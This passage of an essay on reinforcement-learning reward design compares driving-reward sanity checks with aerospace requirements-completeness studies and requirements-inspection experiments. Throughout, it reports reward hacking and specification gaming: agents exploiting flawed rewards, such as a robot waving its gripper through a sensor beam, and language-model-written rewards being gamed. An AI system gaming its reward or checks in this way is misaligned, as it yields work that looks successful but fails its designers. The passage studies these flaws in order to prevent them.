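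Half of the checks have no counterpart among the completeness criteria. Requirements for control software seldom have to state how much progress would offset a collision, so the criteria include no test for that trade-off. The preference check is closest to Leveson's standard of sufficient completeness, because it directly tests whether the reward ranks wanted behaviour above unwanted behaviour.

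The shaping check identifies rewards for a way of driving rather than its outcome. Published rewards encouraged cars to stay near the middle of the lane, steer straight or overtake. Driving this way is often good, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Potential-based shaping would not have changed which policy is best. Eight of the ten rewards studied in depth included shaping, and none of the eight papers stated the true reward separately or guaranteed that shaping left the best policy unchanged.

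Knox and colleagues looked for missing attributes by listing what matters in driving, including progress, collisions, fuel, wear and the passengers' experience. They call this exercise highly subjective. For instance, a penalty for acceleration might or might not count as covering fuel.

### Crashing halfway or staying parked

For the preference check, Knox and colleagues chose two drives that nearly everyone would rank the same way. In τ_crash, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In τ_idle, it never moves from where someone parked it. A reward function passes if its returns agree with people's preferences:

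τ_A ≺ τ_B ⇔ G(τ_A) < G(τ_B)

Here ≺ means "is less preferred than" and G is the return without discounting. Knox and colleagues could estimate both returns for nine of the ten rewards. In the tenth task, a collision appeared to be impossible.

One of the nine reward functions came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It adds 1 per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of added speed, and deducts 2 if the car is entirely in the wrong lane. It deducts only 0.00002 for total collision damage, which equals the reward for moving 0.02 millimetres. On a 1 km route, a car that crashes halfway at 60 km/h while entirely in the wrong lane receives 500 + 3 − 2 ≈ 501, while a parked car receives 0.

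| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Highway driving with overtaking | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Town driving with a motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.42 |

The paper reports a crash return of −515.71 for the crowd task, but its own formula gives about −2,342, which is also consistent with the rest of its calculation.

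Only the intersection and crowd rewards rank the parked car above the car that crashes halfway through its trip. They are the only two of the nine without shaping, and neither rewards partial progress. Most of the others reward every metre travelled or every moment at a good speed, so the reward for half a trip is far larger than the collision penalty.

The warehouse robot's reward fails the same check. A robot that works normally for 300 seconds and then hits something gets a return of 20 − 15 − 5 = 0, against −30 for standing still. Without the time penalty, the returns are 15 and 0, so the collision penalty would still have to exceed 20 for standing still to score higher. Whether this failure matters depends on what the robot hits. People agree about car crashes, but a warehouse manager might accept a dented shelf in exchange for ten deliveries.

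### How many crashes a reward tolerates

The two rewards that passed still had to answer how much risk they accept. Knox and colleagues used a standard idea from utility theory. If people rank a failed gamble below not gambling, and not gambling below a successful gamble, there is some probability of success p at which gambling and abstaining are equally good. For driving, this indifference point satisfies

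G(τ_idle) = p G(τ_succ) + (1 − p) G(τ_crash)

where τ_succ is a completed trip. Solving for p gives

p = [G(τ_idle) − G(τ_crash)] / [G(τ_succ) − G(τ_crash)]

The intersection reward charges 0.01 per step of 0.2 seconds and 10 for a collision, and pays 1 for reaching the other side. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway returns −0.1 − 10 = −10.1. Waiting out the 20-second limit returns −1. So

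p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.835

Under this reward, attempting to cross is better than waiting even if the car crashes on nearly one attempt in six. To compare the result with human driving, Knox and colleagues converted p into distance. At the indifference point, the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for each crash and drives half a trip before the crash itself. With a path of about 0.02 km, that comes to

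(0.835/0.165 + 0.5) × 0.02 ≈ 0.11 km per collision

To be acceptable under the crowd reward, a policy must average about 1 km per collision, the strictest standard of the nine. A policy that meets it could still crash 2,000 times as often as the paper's rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Measuring collisions by distance is harsh on a task set entirely at an intersection, where crashes are more likely than on an open road, but that can hardly explain a gap this large.

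The calculation also shows how a time limit can change the risk that a reward permits. The intersection study allowed 60 seconds when obstacles blocked the car's view. If nothing else changes, the penalty for waiting rises from 1 to 3, and p falls to 0.65. The reward then permits a crash on about one attempt in three, although the collision penalty is unchanged and the blocked view calls for more caution.

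In the 20-second version, the collision penalty would have to be about 180,000, instead of 10, to meet even the drunk teenager's standard of roughly 2,000 km per collision. Designers have a reason to avoid penalties that large, because an agent that still drives badly would correctly learn not to drive at all and might never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a competent policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent learns. In the second approach, the specification keeps the true penalty and the small one is a temporary training aid.

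### From flagged flaws to exploited flaws

The same people wrote and applied the checks, and they trained no policies to test whether agents would exploit the flaws they flagged. Training with a reward function that ranks crashing above parking does not necessarily lead to crashes. All nine reward functions give a higher return for completing the trip than for either, so an agent that can drive safely still earns the most by doing so. The flaw matters when the agent cannot reliably finish the trip, which is common early in training and on difficult routes.

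The papers did not always report speeds and distances, so the returns also depend on assumed values, often a 1 km route. Knox and colleagues expect other reasonable assumptions to give the same qualitative results, which is plausible because the margins in most rows of the table are wide.

A bigger limitation is that the study included no set of rewards known to work well in practice, so it gives no false-alarm rate. Almost every reward failed, and a designer learns little from a failure if good rewards fail too.

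*Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined rewards that two language-model systems, Eureka and URDP, wrote for 20 tasks in which simulated robot hands manipulate objects. Agents exploited 10.4 per cent of Eureka's rewards and 4.7 per cent of URDP's, scoring highly while failing the task. Larger shares, 21.2 and 12.6 per cent respectively, gave so little guidance that the agents learned almost nothing. Nobody applied the sanity checks to these rewards, so the percentages do not measure the checks' hit rate. They do suggest that agents exploit far fewer rewards within a training run than a strict reviewer would fault.

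### Training, watching and adjusting

Most designers find flaws by training an agent, watching it and changing the reward. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues worked this way, as did 92 per cent of the 24 practitioners surveyed for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023). Developers of language models do something similar. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) lists repeatedly patching the environment and reward as one of the current remedies for reward hacking.

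Trial and error requires no foresight, and it probably explains why Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers. Their one example of a loophole was a racing car that kept to the centre of the track, as its reward encouraged, and so missed the fastest line. But trial and error shows a designer only the behaviour that a particular algorithm finds in a limited time. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train for longer once they have settled on a reward, which gives the agent more time to find loopholes that the short runs missed. They accept trial and error for tuning a separate shaping reward, or when a designer watches an agent and changes their mind about what the task should be.

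Booth and colleagues tested the practice on a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, which has food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should be hungry for as few of them as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did at the real task. They then changed a training setting, ranked the functions again, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11. The learning rate is the fairer test, since discounting is arguably part of the task, but those rankings were also nearly unrelated.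 Comparisons between algorithms, on 107 functions, gave values from −0.08 to 0.25. A reward that a designer tuned using one algorithm may therefore do badly with another.

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward for this task. They then computed the best policy under each reward and checked whether it did as well at the real task as the best policy under the true measure. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the rewards passed. Only 47 per cent passed with them in opposite corners, so more than half the participants had failed to specify the task in all its layouts. Each new agent trained on a random layout, so a participant who trained only a few might never have seen the hardest one.

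Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked in the easy layouts, 15 had overfitted. Each had discarded a reward that performed much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms.

Most participants (83 per cent) chose reward values by judging how good each state was, without considering how rewards add up. One gave 0.3 for every step on which the agent was hungry but not thirsty. The best policy was then to stay at the water and keep drinking, which earned up to 60 over the episode. The participant could have found this problem before training by asking how much the agent would earn if it waited forever. Only 30 per cent of participants mentioned accumulation, although half noticed a mistake they had made and changed the reward because of it.

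This was one toy task with a one-hour time limit. Three of Booth's co-authors also worked on the driving study, so the two studies are not independent. Still, the experts failed on a grid with at most 36 squares, where a program could compute the right answer.

Language models can now run the whole cycle of writing a reward, training an agent and revising the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six such methods and tested 30 design choices, of which only four clearly helped. Higher scores did not reliably mean better behaviour. On a benchmark of simulated humanoid robots, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, but the two human raters judged all nine unnatural. In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a simulated patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm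 with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

The researchers wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both received about as much reward as the trained policies. The researchers had already seen the trained robots flail, but a reviewer could have run the same test on the walking and crawling rewards before any training. Their study of naturalness was small, and the only raters were two of the researchers.

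### Scoring a reward before training

The preference check gives a pass or fail on one pair of trajectories. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), by Muslimani and colleagues, extends it to many pairs with a measure called the trajectory alignment coefficient. People state which trajectory they prefer in each pair, and a program computes which has the higher return. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the formula, a version of Kendall's tau:

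σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)]

P is the number of pairs on which the reward and the people agree, and Q the number on which they disagree. X₀ and Y₀ count pairs tied on one side only. The measure scores the reward function together with its discount factor. This is useful because discounting, which Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* lists as a source of misalignment, is not one of the eight sanity checks.

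Five comparisons are enough to score the warehouse robot's reward. The returns are in brackets, first under the original reward and then without the time penalty.

| People prefer | To | Original reward | Without time penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended policy (10; 40) | Rough handling (30; 60) | Disagrees | Disagrees |
| Intended policy | Waving the gripper (1,170; 1,200) | Disagrees | Disagrees |
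| Intended policy | Standing still (−30; 0) | Agrees | Agrees |
| Intended policy | Crashing at once (−5; −5) | Agrees | Agrees |
| Standing still | Crashing at once | Disagrees | Agrees |

With no ties, the score is (2 − 3)/5 = −0.2 for the original reward and (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2 without the time penalty. Removing the penalty does improve the reward, but the worst flaw remains. The score doesn't reflect how serious that flaw is because it counts every pair equally, however large the difference in return. If nobody had thought of the waving gripper, the reward without the time penalty would score (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, and training could still produce a robot that waves.

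The score also needs a lot of data. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used the score to filter rewards for a racing game, and tested how well it predicted which trained agents the judge would prefer. The score was reliable only once the set of preferences had reached a certain size. The full set for this test held 400 preferences, but the main experiments collected ten per round for at most four rounds, which was probably too few for the filter to help.

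Checking a reward function against more data of the same kind may not be enough. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that a reward function learned from data can have a low error on its test data and still produce a policy far worse than the best available. This happens mainly because training moves the agent towards behaviour that was rare or absent in the data. A hand-written reward function that agrees with people on a fixed set of trajectories carries the same risk.

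One response is to search for revealing cases instead of waiting for someone to think of them. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that picks test environments likely to expose faults in a draft reward, which the designer then revises. In simulated driving, one useful environment was a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the car crashed. A rule that picked environments by apparent difficulty did worse. The designer was also simulated, so the experiments do not show how well people would use such a tool. In Hungry Thirsty, though, showing the experts the opposite-corner layout would have exposed the fault in most of their rewards.

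### Catalogues of reward hacking

Sorting known failures by the completeness criterion that would have caught them could show which criteria matter most. A brief literature search found no study that does this, and existing catalogues use other categories. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents 26 cases and divides the reward-hacking ones by whether the fault was in the reward or the environment. *HARVE* (2026) groups failures of text-scoring models by symptom, such as invented sources or confident errors.

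Some cases are easy to match with a criterion afterwards. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent playing Pokémon Red that earned a reward whenever the screen looked new. It stayed in the first town watching animated flowers and water, because the animation kept producing new images. Asking how often the agent could collect the reward would have pointed to the problem. In a game of hide-and-seek, the hiders picked up a wall and ran away with it forever, because the designers had not put a boundary around the playing area. The missing boundary belongs with the environment assumptions, but the catalogue notes that the case could have gone in either group. The designers fixed it by adding both walls and a penalty for leaving.

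Such matching relies on hindsight, as do studies that sorted spacecraft software errors. A fairer test would give reviewers the original specifications, including some that nobody has managed to exploit, and count the flaws they find and their false alarms.

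## What the criteria caught in spacecraft and aircraft software

Most field evidence on the completeness criteria comes from errors that testing or flight had already exposed. Researchers reviewed the records of these errors to see whether missing requirements had caused them. In one study, on cockpit displays, reviewers instead applied a checklist of the criteria to requirements that the project was still writing, which is closer to what a reward designer would do before training.

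### Errors found while testing Voyager and Galileo

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied 87 software errors from the Voyager spacecraft and 122 from Galileo, all with potentially significant or catastrophic effects. Testers found them during integration and system testing, before launch but long after the requirements stage. Lutz traced each error from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to the flaw in the development process that made the mistake likely.

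About half of the faults (52 per cent on Voyager and 47 per cent on Galileo) were in functions that the software performed incorrectly. In other cases the software omitted a necessary operation, often a check that its input was reasonable. The remaining faults were wrong values in a condition or limit, and incorrect interactions with other components.

Apart from the interface faults, the main human cause was that developers had failed to recognise or understand a requirement. Missing requirements contributed to nearly half of the safety-related errors with this cause. Completeness criteria target those errors, but they help less when a programmer misreads a requirement that is in the document.

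The great majority of interface faults came from poor communication between teams, often between programmers and systems engineers. Programmers lacked documentation of how the hardware behaved and made wrong assumptions about it. A reward designer similarly depends on whoever wrote the simulator or installed the belt sensor to explain how it behaves.

Faults in conditions and limits had a 73 per cent chance of being safety-related, and a completeness check can easily miss them. The checklist only requires each input to have a latest time of validity, so a specification with the wrong time passes. The check can miss a wrong reward weight in the same way, as the penalty of 5 for each broken parcel showed.

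Lutz recommends that specifications account for all the values an input could take, not only those it is allowed to take. For the warehouse robot's light beam, those values would include signals that the gripper causes.

In her companion study, "Targeting Safety-Related Errors During Software Requirements Analysis", Lutz compared the plain-English checklist with the causes of safety-related errors from spacecraft testing. Lutz and colleagues later described the study as measuring how often the checklist addressed an error's cause. The share of matches is not a detection rate, because a match means only that the checklist contains a question about what went wrong. To find the error, a reviewer would also have had to ask that question about the right input and notice that the answer was missing. The share also does not account for false alarms, because the comparison starts from known errors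 and never applies the questions to sound requirements.

The publications list on Lutz's website dates the error study to January 1993 and the checklist study to that December. So when she evaluated the checklist, she already knew what kinds of errors spacecraft testing turned up, although the criteria behind the checklist were older.

### Thirty-four issues in cockpit displays

In the late 1990s, Rockwell was developing a family of cockpit displays that would share software across several types of aircraft. The displays could show up to 24 items from the components under study, such as the aircraft's orientation and the autopilot's status. Because a fault could contribute to a catastrophic failure, the software would need certification at the highest level of criticality.

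Lutz and colleagues reviewed the requirements while the project was still deciding which features all the displays would share and which would vary. They started from the specifications for three existing aircraft and drew models of two components, including state diagrams. They applied 28 of the 46 items on the extended checklist to a component with eight states, but only five key items to the other component, which had 74 states. They found 34 issues through the modelling and the checklist combined.

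| What happened to the issue | Number |
|---|---|
| An update to the requirements or domain specifications resolved it | 11 |
| It stayed open for the developers to decide | 9 |
| Other software's requirements or design details answered it | 8 |
| The analysts had misunderstood something or made an error | 6 |

The 20 issues in the first two rows, or 59 per cent, appear to have been about something missing or undecided. For example, nobody had written a requirement to display an icon again after an error flag cleared. The other 14 issues took up the project's time without changing its requirements. That rate of false alarms is tolerable if each takes a short conversation to settle, and a similar rate would probably be acceptable for an afternoon's reward review before an expensive training run.

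The study can't give a detection rate, because nobody knew how many gaps the requirements contained. It also doesn't separate the issues found with the checklist from those the analysts noticed while drawing the models. Comparing the three existing aircraft may also have helped, because a case covered in one aircraft's specification but missing from another's gives a reader a reason to ask why. The designer of a new reward often has no earlier version to compare it with.

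The checklist had no items directly about NAT, the facts about the environment, but the review uncovered hidden assumptions about what all the displays shared. Most of the gaps were easy to close by updating the project's stated assumptions, but Lutz and colleagues thought they might have been difficult to fix after the project had chosen a design.

The analysts also searched for hazards directly. They worked forwards from possible faults, asking what would happen if a data item was missing, late or wrong, and identified nine possible hazardous situations. They then worked backwards from the three that worried them most to find combinations of events that could cause them. One of the three was an autopilot that is engaged while the display shows that it is not. These searches led them to recommend further requirements, such as a check to prevent inconsistent displays.

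The analysts wrote each result as a "what if" paired with a "handled by", so that the project's experts could quickly confirm or correct it. In one pair, the "what if" was input data arriving faster than the software could take it, and the "handled by" was the software ignoring the excess. A reward designer could use the same format. For the warehouse robot, "What if the gripper breaks the light beam?" would have no "handled by".

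### New requirements after launch

Reviews and tests don't catch every missing requirement. At NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, operators file a report whenever a spacecraft behaves differently from what they expect, even if no part has failed. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution* (2003), analysed 189 of the most critical reports from seven spacecraft launched between 1989 and 1999.

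Of these, 145 led to changes outside the flight software, such as changes to operating procedures or ground programs. The other 44 concerned the flight software. Engineers dealt with 15 by changing only the code and nine by changing the design. Eleven needed a new software requirement. The remaining nine included two faulty patches, a fix that the project dropped because of its cost and schedule, and five reports that the researchers could not yet classify.

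Four of the new requirements had the software compensate for hardware. In one case, the software had switched off a failed component that had two backups. Engineers then realized that both backups might fail in a worse way, so the software needed to be able to turn the first component back on.

The other seven dealt with rare events:

- In an unforeseen scenario, the software used obsolete data.
- The software requested data just as it became unavailable, and several components lost synchronization.
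- Three rare scenarios caused overflows. In one, two redundant units both failed and a message queue filled up.
- Debris interfered with a spacecraft's ability to determine its position.
- An unanticipated combination of circumstances sent the software down an unusual path through the code.

Lutz's sixteen questions cover most of these in general terms. But a team could have given a sound answer about load in normal operation without imagining that both redundant units would fail.

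Lutz and Mikulski conclude that incomplete requirements did cause harm, but that the missing requirements were "hard" because they involved subtle, rare or unexpected circumstances. They found it difficult to see how developers could readily change their requirements process to prevent such cases. They still recommend thorough hazard analysis and contingency planning, partly because a written record of a scenario helps engineers respond later, even if the team decided against a requirement for it. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) describes requirements discovery as continuing into deployment and beyond.

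A rare event is more worrying in a reward function than in flight software. Nothing rewards a spacecraft for overflowing a queue, so overflows stay rare. But if an agent is rewarded for an event and can cause it, training makes the event common, as happened with the simulated aircraft brakes whose force overflowed to zero.

None of the eleven new requirements corrected an earlier one. Lutz and Mikulski take this as a sign that testing had removed most requirements defects before launch. However, a study of changes to flight software can include only problems on spacecraft that engineers could still reprogram. Two of the seven spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander, were lost before completing their missions, and engineers could not change their software after that.

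### Incidents that more code would have prevented

*Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, a NASA study by Prokop, classifies 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023 in which software behaved unexpectedly. They range from close calls and delays to deaths and lost spacecraft. Six were medical or commercial, and the rest were in aerospace.

For each incident, the reviewers asked, "Could the problem have been averted by adding some code?" They answered yes for 22 incidents, or 40 per cent. NASA's *Considerations for Software Fault Prevention and Tolerance* (2023) lists missing requirements, missing capabilities and failures to handle unanticipated situations in this category. The 40 per cent therefore covers more than the incidents caused by incomplete requirements documents.

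The software on Mars Polar Lander, one of the 22, wrongly registered a sensor signal as a landing and shut the engine down too early. Lutz's third question, about input that arrives when it shouldn't, seems to fit this case well. Another of the 22, the SOHO solar observatory, spun out of contact after its software used data from an unpowered gyroscope. The questions about how long data remains valid might have helped there.

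Prokop also estimated that nine of the 55 incidents depended on knowledge that nobody could have gained beforehand with reasonable effort. One was the loss of a Delta III rocket to an unanticipated oscillation in its control system. Even if all nine are among the 22 incidents with absent code, someone might reasonably have foreseen the other 13, which include Mars Polar Lander and SOHO. This result is more hopeful than Lutz and Mikulski's, though it depends on judgements made in hindsight.

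Prokop doubts that better requirements documents would have prevented many of these incidents, because real requirements are seldom detailed enough. She gives the example of the F-22 fighter, whose software failed at the International Date Line during its first overseas deployment in 2007. She asks whether the requirements should have covered crossing the line, or whether a realistic test flight would have been a better way to find the problem. A reward designer's equivalent of that test flight is a short training run in a realistic environment.

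The 40 per cent figure depends heavily on how people classify the incidents. Prokop does not count the first Ariane 5 rocket or the Phobos 1 spacecraft as cases of absent code. Ariane 5 failed because of an unprotected number-format conversion, and protecting that conversion would have taken more code. Phobos 1 was lost when its operators sent an erroneous command that nothing checked. Jaffe and colleagues would treat a missing response to a bad input as incompleteness, so the share could be higher by their standard.

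The figure also changed quickly. An earlier version, *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (Prokop, 2023), covered 47 incidents and attributed 30 per cent, or about 14, to absent code. If the larger dataset only added eight incidents, either all eight involved absent code or Prokop reclassified some of the original 47. It is safe to conclude that absent code is a common cause of serious incidents, but the exact percentage is unreliable.

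The results fit Leveson's claim that coding errors cause few accidents involving computers. Prokop attributed 16 per cent of the incidents to traditional programming mistakes, and none to a programming language, compiler or operating system.

### Tests by the criteria's own developers

The people who developed the criteria also did most of the evaluation. Lutz led the studies that applied her own checklist. Leveson, who helped create the criteria, reports that experiments on American and Japanese spacecraft systems supported their usefulness in finding commonly omitted information. Prokop's count is independent, but it does not test whether a reviewer using the criteria would have found anything.

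Leveson also supervised Atherton, who studied several problems at an engine company besides the fireball during start-up, including a loss of redundancy between pressure sensors, anomalies in low-thrust warnings, and difficulties with field maintenance. He concluded that more comprehensive completeness checks, together with specifications that recorded their assumptions, could have caught a pattern of common problems. The company kept its assumptions in separate documents, and its processes put too little emphasis on identifying them.

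The start-up incident also shows how long a gap can go unnoticed. Only two of the roughly seven requirements errors were new in that version of the software. Other factors had masked most of the rest until the pilots operated the engine in a way the designers had not foreseen. A reward function that worked in earlier training runs could have hidden flaws for the same reason. The warehouse robot might behave well for months because its arm is too short to reach the light beam, then start waving at it after an upgrade extends its reach.

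Atherton relied on hindsight, as Lutz did in her studies of spacecraft errors. The cockpit study avoids that problem, but it covers only one project.

None of these studies included a comparison group. Engineers who read the display requirements for the same number of hours without a checklist might have found as many issues. Only controlled experiments, in which different reviewers read the same document with different methods, can measure what a checklist adds.

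### Hazard analysis that generates requirements

A general checklist cannot include facts that matter to only one system, such as the order in which a batch reactor's valves must open. Leveson's later method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts with the harms a system could cause and derives requirements from them, so an engineer can use it before having a finished document to check.

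In her slides *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements*, Leveson contrasts this with older methods such as fault trees, which treat an accident as a chain of failures. Engineers who think this way try to stop individual parts from failing and often write safety requirements as probabilities. In one of her examples, the chance that all of an aircraft's wheels brake inadvertently after the pilots have committed to take-off must be less than five in a billion flights. A programmer can't tell from that number when the software should apply the brakes.

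STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as designed. Engineers applied the method ad hoc until *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) gave it a systematic procedure. The analyst lists the accidents and hazards, then draws the control loops and the commands that pass through them. For each command, the analyst builds a table of the situations in which the controller might give it. The table shows when it would be hazardous to give the command and when it would be hazardous to withhold it.

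Thomas demonstrates the procedure on train doors and on the valves that close off steam lines in a nuclear power plant. For the warehouse robot, a short table for the command to open the gripper might look like this:

| Situation | Robot opens the gripper | Robot keeps it closed |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel just above the belt | Delivers the parcel | Delays the delivery |
| Parcel a metre above the belt | May break the parcel | No harm |
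| Parcel above a packer's head | May injure the packer | No harm |
| Packer's hand caught in the gripper | Frees the hand | Injures the packer |
| Hand caught, with the parcel a metre up | Frees the hand but may break the parcel | Injures the packer |

Each harmful entry suggests a requirement, for example that the robot must not release a parcel from more than a few centimetres up. In the last row, that requirement conflicts with the need to free a trapped hand, so the designers have to decide which takes priority. Thomas presents techniques to automate the analysis and the generation of formal requirements, and a way to detect conflicts between safety requirements and the system's other requirements.

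The table also gives a reward designer outcomes that are not in the formula, such as a trapped hand. An analyst can fill it in without a trained policy, because judging whether a command would be harmful in a given situation does not require knowing whether the robot will ever get into that situation.

Thomas argues that older techniques look for too narrow a range of causes, overlooking flawed requirements, software errors and harmful interactions between components. Measuring how much STPA adds in practice requires giving the same system to teams using each method, then comparing the hazards they find and miss and the hours they spend. Without such figures, the case for using STPA on rewards depends on how well the procedure fits the problem.

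The gripper table would probably not reveal the robot's highest-reward exploit, because waving an empty gripper through a light beam injures nobody and breaks nothing. A reviewer could find it by treating the reward function as the controller, "give a reward of 2" as its command, and the light beam as its sensor. The table would then list the situations in which the function might give the reward. Giving it is right when a new parcel arrives and wrong when an old parcel or an empty gripper interrupts the beam. The beam gives the same reading in all three cases, so the reviewer could see that the reward function needs another sensor.

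## How many defects human reviewers find

Experiments on requirements inspections have comparison groups, which the spacecraft and aircraft studies lacked. In an inspection, several people separately check a requirements document for defects, then usually meet to combine their lists. Researchers compare the teams' detection rates, the share of known defects each team finds.

### Three ways to read a specification

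Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, tested three reading methods on 48 graduate students in 16 teams. Each team inspected the requirements for two control systems, a water-level monitor for a steam generator (24 pages) and a car's cruise control (31 pages). The researchers knew of 42 faults in the first document and 26 in the second, all of which were either in the original documents or introduced by accident when the researchers adapted them. The students had two hours to read each document, and each team could then meet for up to two hours.

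Every reader received a classification of faults. It separated omissions, such as a missing function or a missing description of the environment, from faults in what the document does state, such as ambiguity or inconsistency. What else the readers received depended on the method:

- Unaided readers received nothing more.
- Checklist readers all received the same detailed questions, which the researchers took from several industrial checklists. A typical question on such lists is how the system handles input that arrives faster than it can process it, which is close to Lutz's questions about load.
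- Scenario readers each received a step-by-step procedure, called a scenario, for finding one class of fault. Within a team, one person looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions, and the third for missing or ambiguous functions.

Porter and Votta (1998), in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies, a telecommunications company. The table gives the teams' average detection rates in both experiments.

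| Document and readers | Unaided | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water-level monitor, students | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Cruise control, students | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Water-level monitor, professionals | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Cruise control, professionals | 27% | 15% | 33% |

In each document, students with scenarios found 14 percentage points more of the faults than unaided students. Students with checklists did no better than unaided students, and professionals with checklists did significantly worse than unaided professionals. Even with scenarios, the average student team missed 43 per cent of the faults in one document and 55 per cent in the other. The best team, made up of students, found 74 per cent of the water-level faults, and the worst, made up of professionals, found 12 per cent (three out of 26) of the cruise-control faults.

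Each figure for the professionals is an average of only two teams. It isn't clear why they found fewer faults than the students. The students were taking a course in formal methods, which may have helped because most of each document was in a formal notation. Teams that started with scenarios had to use them for the second document too, because they could not unlearn them, so Porter and Votta could not rule out that those teams were simply more able.

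The true detection rates were probably lower than those in the table, because nobody can count the defects that both the reviewers and the researchers missed. A group in Linköping later reused the same documents and added more defects to the list.

### Why checklists and meetings added little

Porter and Votta argue that checklist questions are too general and give readers no concrete method for answering them. Every checklist reader also has the same job, so a team's members may check the same things and miss the same defects. A scenario replaces a question with steps to carry out. In the scenario for missing functions, for instance, the reader identifies details such as the required precision.

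The warehouse robot shows how much this can matter. One question for reviewers was how often the robot can collect each reward. A reviewer might answer "once every 30 seconds", which is correct for a robot that works as intended, and move on. A scenario for the same question could have four steps for each positive reward:

1. Write down the sensor reading that triggers the reward.
2. List every action that could cause that reading, including actions that no sensible robot would take.
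3. Estimate the shortest time in which the robot could repeat each action.
4. Work out the return from repeating it for a whole episode, and compare it with the intended return.

In the second step, the reviewer would list three actions the robot can repeat: delivering a parcel every 30 seconds, for a return of 10; putting an old one back every 4 seconds, for about 270; and waving the gripper every second, for 1,170. Writing such a procedure is easy for someone who already knows about both exploits. The procedure also wouldn't reveal that the robot breaks parcels, because breaking them triggers no reward.

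Porter and Votta estimated that their scenarios addressed only about half of the faults the checklist covered, but the student teams with scenarios still found more faults overall. *Are the Perspectives Really Different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000) summarizes the results: these teams did better than the other teams on the faults their scenarios targeted and about as well on the rest.

On balance, the meetings did not increase the number of faults found. Student teams first noticed 3.9 per cent of the faults at the meeting but left out another 7.2 per cent that a member had found beforehand. For professionals, the figures were 5.0 and 6.7 per cent. Neither net loss was significantly different from zero. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues may persuade a reader that a real fault is not one, or the reader may forget why it seemed like one. They suspect that the losses are larger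 in industry, where one or two weeks, rather than a day or two, often pass between reading and meeting.

Reward reviewers could avoid most of these losses by merging their written lists and removing an item only when someone writes down why it is harmless. They may still want to meet for other purposes, such as deciding how large the penalty for a broken parcel should be.

### Replications and pooled results

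Other groups used the same two documents to test whether scenarios help. *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio, 1997) found no evidence that they do. Regnell and colleagues summarise that study and those by Miller's group at Strathclyde and Sandahl's group in Linköping.

| Experiment | Readers | Did scenarios give higher detection rates? |
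|---|---|---|
| Maryland (the original) | 48 students | Yes |
| Lucent | 18 professionals | Yes |
| Bari (Fusaro and colleagues) | 30, at a university | No |
| Strathclyde | 50, at a university | Only for the cruise control |
| Linköping | 24, at a university | No |

Two of the three original researchers ran the Lucent experiment, so no independent group fully reproduced the advantage. The finding about meetings was better supported, since teams at Bari, Strathclyde and Lucent all gained nothing from them.

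Hayes (1999) pooled the five experiments in *Research synthesis in software engineering*. Regnell and colleagues report that the effect varied too much in size for a single average to describe it. Proposed explanations are that the readers in Maryland and at Lucent knew the notation better, and that cruise control was more common in American cars than in European ones. The second explanation fits the Strathclyde result poorly, because scenarios helped readers there with the cruise control but not with the water-level monitor.

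Other researchers divided the work by point of view instead of class of fault. In perspective-based reading, one reviewer reads as a user, another as a designer and another as a tester. Each builds something from the document, such as a set of test cases, and notices defects when the document doesn't supply what they need. *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (Basili, Green and colleagues, 1996) reports tests of the method with NASA staff. Individuals who used it found more defects than unaided readers in general documents, but not in documents from their own field. When the researchers combined individual results into simulated teams, the teams using the method did better on both kinds of document.

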